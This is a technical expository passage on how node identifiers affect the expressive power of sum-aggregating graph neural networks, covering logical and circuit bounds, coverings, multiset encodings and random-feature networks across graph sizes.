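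Sum networks that use only ReLU can also compute a property that order-invariant first-order logic can't express, "more p-neighbours than q-neighbours", and they don't need keys to do so. In a star with 2ᵏ leaves labelled p and 2ᵏ labelled q, the property is false at the centre, and adding one p-leaf makes it true. But if the nodes of both stars are ordered with the centre first, then the p-leaves, then the q-leaves, any formula with at most k nested quantifiers has the same truth value at both centres. This is because Duplicator wins the k-round Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game, as both runs of p-leaves are too long for k rounds to distinguish their lengths.

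### Adding counting to the logic

Order-invariant FO+C is a logical upper bound for key-invariant sum networks with ReLU and rational weights. Its formulas can count and do arithmetic as in FO+C, and they can also compare nodes in a linear order, provided that the choice of order doesn't affect whether they are true. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* derives this bound from Grohe's translation of networks into FO+C, which also works when the nodes start with whole numbers as inputs. The translation is exact for sums and maxima, but it only approximates the network's values for averages because they involve division.

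Since the network gives the same answer for all keys, one can choose convenient ones. Given a linear order on the n nodes of a graph, let the keys be 1, …, n in this order. The key of y is then the number of nodes up to and including y, which FO+C expresses as #z.(z ≤ y). The sum of the keys of x's neighbours becomes

#(y, z).(E(x, y) ∧ z ≤ y).

In the graph with edges ab, ac and cd and the order a, b, c, d, the neighbours of a have keys 2 and 3. At a, the term counts the five pairs (b, a), (b, b), (c, a), (c, b) and (c, c). A different order would change the keys but not the network's answer, so the complete formula is order-invariant. FO+C can carry out the arithmetic, so the proof doesn't have to eliminate it. Because the proof relies on this, it doesn't extend to arbitrary combination functions.

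Order-invariant FO+C defines exactly the queries in uniform TC⁰, the circuit class that also bounds ReLU sum networks without keys. Grohe derives this from a 1990 theorem of Barrington, Immerman and Straubing. A circuit reads a graph as a string of bits, with a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge. This string depends on the order in which the nodes are listed, so the circuit computes a property of the graph only if its answer is the same for every order. Order-invariance imposes the same condition on a formula.

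With random identifiers, a similar bound becomes exact if the network may differ for each graph size. Grohe shows that families of networks with bounded depth, polynomially growing total weight and a global readout compute exactly the queries in non-uniform TC⁰, when they must give the right answer with probability at least 3/4. With high probability the random numbers are all different and so define a linear order, which is what the logic needs to express everything in TC⁰. Conversely, repeating the computation lowers the probability of error until, for each n, some fixed choice of random numbers gives the right answer on all graphs with n nodes. One can then build these numbers into the circuit. Grohe leaves open what such families compute without a readout.

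### Encoding a neighbourhood as one number

A node query is strongly local if, for some radius r, the answer at v depends only on the nodes within distance r of v, their labels and the edges between them. Any query that a key-invariant network computes without a readout is strongly local, because the number of layers limits the radius. Conversely, Soeteman and colleagues prove that key-invariant sum networks with arbitrary combination functions can compute every strongly local query.

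The proof needs a function f from the reals to the reals such that different finite multisets always have different sums

f(x₁) + … + f(x_m).

Without keys, logarithms of primes were enough, because there were only countably many colours to encode. Keys can be any real numbers, so the proof instead uses a Hamel basis, a set B of reals such that every real number can be written in exactly one way as a combination of finitely many elements of B with rational coefficients. B has as many elements as there are real numbers, so some f maps the reals one to one onto B. If the values of f had the same sum over two different multisets, subtracting one sum from the other would give a combination of elements of B that equals 0 and has integer coefficients, not all 0. This is impossible, because the only way to write 0 as a combination of elements of B is with all coefficients 0.

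Each layer applies f before summing, then combines the result with the node's own value in a way that loses no information. After two layers, a node can tell whether it lies on a triangle:

| Information at the node with key 1 | Triangle with keys 1, 2, 3 | Six-cycle with keys 1, …, 6 in order |
|---|---|---|
| After one layer | neighbours 2 and 3 | neighbours 2 and 6 |
| After two layers | 2 is adjacent to 1 and 3; 3 is adjacent to 1 and 2 | 2 is adjacent to 1 and 3; 6 is adjacent to 1 and 5 |
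| On a triangle? | yes | no |

In general, after r + 1 layers a node's value encodes everything within distance r of the node. A final function maps this value to the right answer, but that function may be uncomputable. The usual construction of a Hamel basis also gives no formula for f.

No continuous function can replace f. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) cites the result that a continuous encoding of all multisets of up to n real numbers must produce at least n numbers. A network with vectors of fixed length therefore can't encode neighbourhoods of every size in this way. The paper shows that 2n + 1 neurons with random weights are almost always enough if the activation function is analytic (given by a power series around each point) and not a polynomial, such as the sigmoid.

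Summing ReLU encodings cannot distinguish all multisets, however many neurons the encoding uses. Each function built from ReLU and weighted sums is linear beyond some number N, so it gives the multisets {{N + 1, N + 4}} and {{N + 2, N + 3}} the same sum. Even an analytic encoding has a practical weakness, because its values for two multisets can be much closer together than the multisets themselves. In an experiment without keys, Amir and colleagues compared networks with colour refinement on 600 graphs. With one number per node, ReLU networks failed to match colour refinement on 17 graphs, while networks with the hyperbolic tangent or the sine always matched it. With 100 numbers per node, the ReLU networks also always matched it.

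### Coverings

Sum networks with continuous combination functions are limited in much the same way as max networks, but with coverings in place of functional bisimulations. A covering from (G, u) to (H, v) is a function h from the nodes of G to the nodes of H that maps u to v, preserves labels and edges, and matches the neighbours of every node x one to one with the neighbours of h(x). When such a covering exists, any key-invariant sum network with continuous combination functions that accepts (H, v) also accepts (G, u). Equivalently, the complement of the query that the network computes is closed under coverings.

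The six-cycle covers the triangle if opposite nodes map to the same corner. Suppose a continuous network accepts a node of a triangle with keys 1, 2 and 3, with output z > 0. If the keys around the six-cycle are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, each node receives the same sums as the corner it maps to, so the output at a corresponding node is also z. As in the proof for max networks, changing the last three keys to 1 + ε, 2 + ε and 3 + ε for a small ε > 0 makes all the keys different and keeps the output positive, so the network also accepts a node of the six-cycle, which contains no triangle. Hence no such network computes "x lies on a triangle".

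A centre with two leaves doesn't cover a single edge, because both leaves would map to the same node. The theorem therefore allows sum networks to distinguish these two graphs, which they can do by counting neighbours.

A similar construction works for any connected graph G with a cycle. We take two copies of G, remove the same cycle edge uv from both, and join u in each copy to v in the other. The result is a connected graph with twice as many nodes that covers G, so a continuous network that accepts G also accepts this graph. If G is a tree, a sum network can recognise it even without keys. Walks that never immediately backtrack have bounded length in a tree but can be arbitrarily long in a graph with a cycle, and colour refinement detects this difference. Continuous sum networks can thus recognise a connected graph G exactly when G is a finite tree, with or without keys.

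### Two routes to a labelled node

Keys still add expressive power to continuous sum networks. Soeteman and colleagues give the example of a triangle in which one node has the label p and the distinguished node u is one of the other two. A key-invariant network with ReLU and the sigmoid can reject this pointed triangle and accept every other connected pointed graph.

The network first evaluates a GML formula with these conditions:

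- u has exactly two neighbours, one labelled p and one not.
- The neighbour labelled p has exactly two neighbours, neither of them labelled p.
- The other neighbour has exactly two neighbours, one labelled p and one not.

If the formula is true, u has exactly one p-node as a neighbour, and exactly one two-step walk from u ends at a p-node. In the triangle, this neighbour is also where the two-step walk ends. Any connected graph where this happens must be the triangle, because u and its two neighbours have no further neighbours.

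To compare the two end nodes, the network reuses an encoding from the max network for ◇≥2 p: every p-node sends the sigmoid of its key, and every other node sends 0. The network then outputs

x + |y − z|,

where x is 0 if the GML formula is true and 1 otherwise. The number y is the sum over u's neighbours, and z is the sum over all walks of two steps from u.

On a six-cycle with two opposite p-nodes, the formula is also true at an unlabelled node, but the routes lead to different p-nodes:

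| Graph | y | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Six-cycle, keys far apart | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Six-cycle, keys close together | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The network accepts the six-cycle whatever the keys are. No network without keys can separate the two graphs, because the six-cycle covers the labelled triangle and corresponding nodes therefore have the same colours. The covering theorem allows a continuous network to reject the triangle and accept the six-cycle, but not the reverse.

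The same method can compare any two nodes if the network can reach each of them by exactly one walk whose steps satisfy given GML formulas. The walk must be unique because a sum adds the keys from all such walks, whereas a maximum ignores repetitions.

### When the output can't approach 0

Under the gap policy, which requires an output of at least 1 or at most 0, keys add no expressive power to continuous sum networks, because replacing every key with the constant 1 leaves the answers unchanged. If a key-invariant network accepts a node, its output there stays at least 1 as the graph's distinct keys all approach 1, so by continuity it is also at least 1 when all keys equal 1. Outputs of at most 0 stay at most 0 in the same way. The replacement doesn't change the network's combination functions, so under this policy a key-invariant ReLU network, like one without keys, can't compute "an even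 number of neighbours".

If the network only has to avoid the output 0, its outputs may approach 0 as the keys approach 1, and this argument fails. Keys still don't help, but the proof uses coverings instead. The same change-of-sign argument as for max networks shows that the network gives the same answer on any graph and its coverings. Leighton proved in 1982 that two connected finite graphs have a common finite covering if colour refinement can't separate them. For example, the twelve-cycle covers both the triangle and the four-cycle, so the network gives the same answer on all three. The query is therefore invariant under colour refinement. Since it is also strongly local, a continuous sum network without keys can compute it, though perhaps with different combination functions.

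### Semilinear functions and squaring

A semilinear combination function can jump at 0, so a semilinear network can swap yes and no answers. It can therefore accept the labelled triangle and reject all other connected pointed graphs, which no continuous sum network can do. Soeteman and colleagues show that key-invariant sum networks can recognise every connected pointed graph up to isomorphism if their combination functions can also square numbers.

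As in the construction for max networks, the network lists the keys in descending order and then tries all ways of matching them with the nodes of the target graph. To find the largest key without taking a maximum, it repeatedly computes the average of the remaining keys and discards those below it. For example, the average of 1, 8 and 9 is 6, so 8 and 9 remain. Their average is 8.5, so only 9 remains. Semilinear functions can't divide by a variable number, but the number of keys to average is bounded, so the network can have a separate case for each possible number.

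Checking that only one key remains requires squaring. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m times the sum of the squares of m non-zero numbers is at least the square of their sum, with equality only if all the numbers are equal. For example, both sides are 64 for 4 and 4, but for 3 and 5 the left side is 2 · (9 + 25) = 68 and the right side is 64. With a global sum readout, the network can count all the nodes directly, so it does not need squaring or a connected graph.

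Semilinear networks still can't compute every strongly local query, because there are only countably many such networks. It is open whether order-invariant FO+C can express everything that key-invariant semilinear sum networks compute. Grohe's translation covers only continuous activation functions.

### Restricting the possible keys

These results assume that keys can be any real numbers. In practice, they may be decimals with a fixed number of digits, for example. Suppose all keys come from a fixed set whose elements are at least some distance ε > 0 apart, and the network's answer only has to be the same for all choices of keys from this set. Continuous sum networks can then compute every strongly local query, even under the gap policy. The covering argument no longer applies because keys can't change by arbitrarily small amounts.

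To construct such a network, one can number the possible combinations of key and label 0, 1, 2, … and represent number k by eᵏ. For example, the multiset {{0, 0, 3}} has the sum 2 + e³. Different multisets have different sums because e is transcendental, so it is not a root of any non-zero polynomial with integer coefficients. As with the logarithms of primes, a continuous function can map each of these sums to any chosen value, so the network can perform colour refinement on nodes that all start with different colours.

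If the keys come from a bounded interval, such as the numbers between 0 and 1, ReLU networks can run the test for the labelled triangle without the sigmoid, and so compute a query that no sum network without keys can compute. Soeteman and colleagues leave open whether keys that can be any real number also help ReLU sum networks. They show that no algorithm can decide whether a given ReLU sum network is key-invariant, because no algorithm can decide whether such a network accepts some node of some graph.

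Bounded random identifiers raise a related problem if one network must work on graphs of every size. Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, study networks that start from random numbers and classify a whole graph by their average output. They assume that changing every random number by at most δ changes the output by at most Lδ, where L doesn't depend on the graph. This is true of standard ReLU networks that take averages or maxima over neighbours and average over all nodes at the end. It is also true of those that sum over a bounded number of neighbours.

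Under this assumption, one can round the random numbers to finitely many values. If they lie between 0 and 1 and L = 10, rounding to 500 evenly spaced values changes the average output by at most 0.01, however large the graph is. In a graph with more than 500 nodes, some nodes must share a value, so the rounded numbers are no longer unique identifiers.

Nerem and colleagues use this to construct pairs of graphs that such networks can't reliably tell apart. Each pair contains many blocks made of two triangles or a six-cycle, connected so that hiding the difference in one place hides it everywhere. With q equally likely values, all six nodes of a block have the same value with probability q⁻⁵. This happens in both a block of triangles and the corresponding six-cycle with probability q⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024 for q = 2. With 10,000 such pairs of blocks, the difference stays visible with a probability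 of only about 1 in 17,500. For fixed q, the number of independent runs needed to distinguish the graphs therefore grows exponentially with their size. No network of this kind can approximate every bounded property of graphs with the same accuracy at all sizes, even if any two nodes are at most a fixed distance apart.
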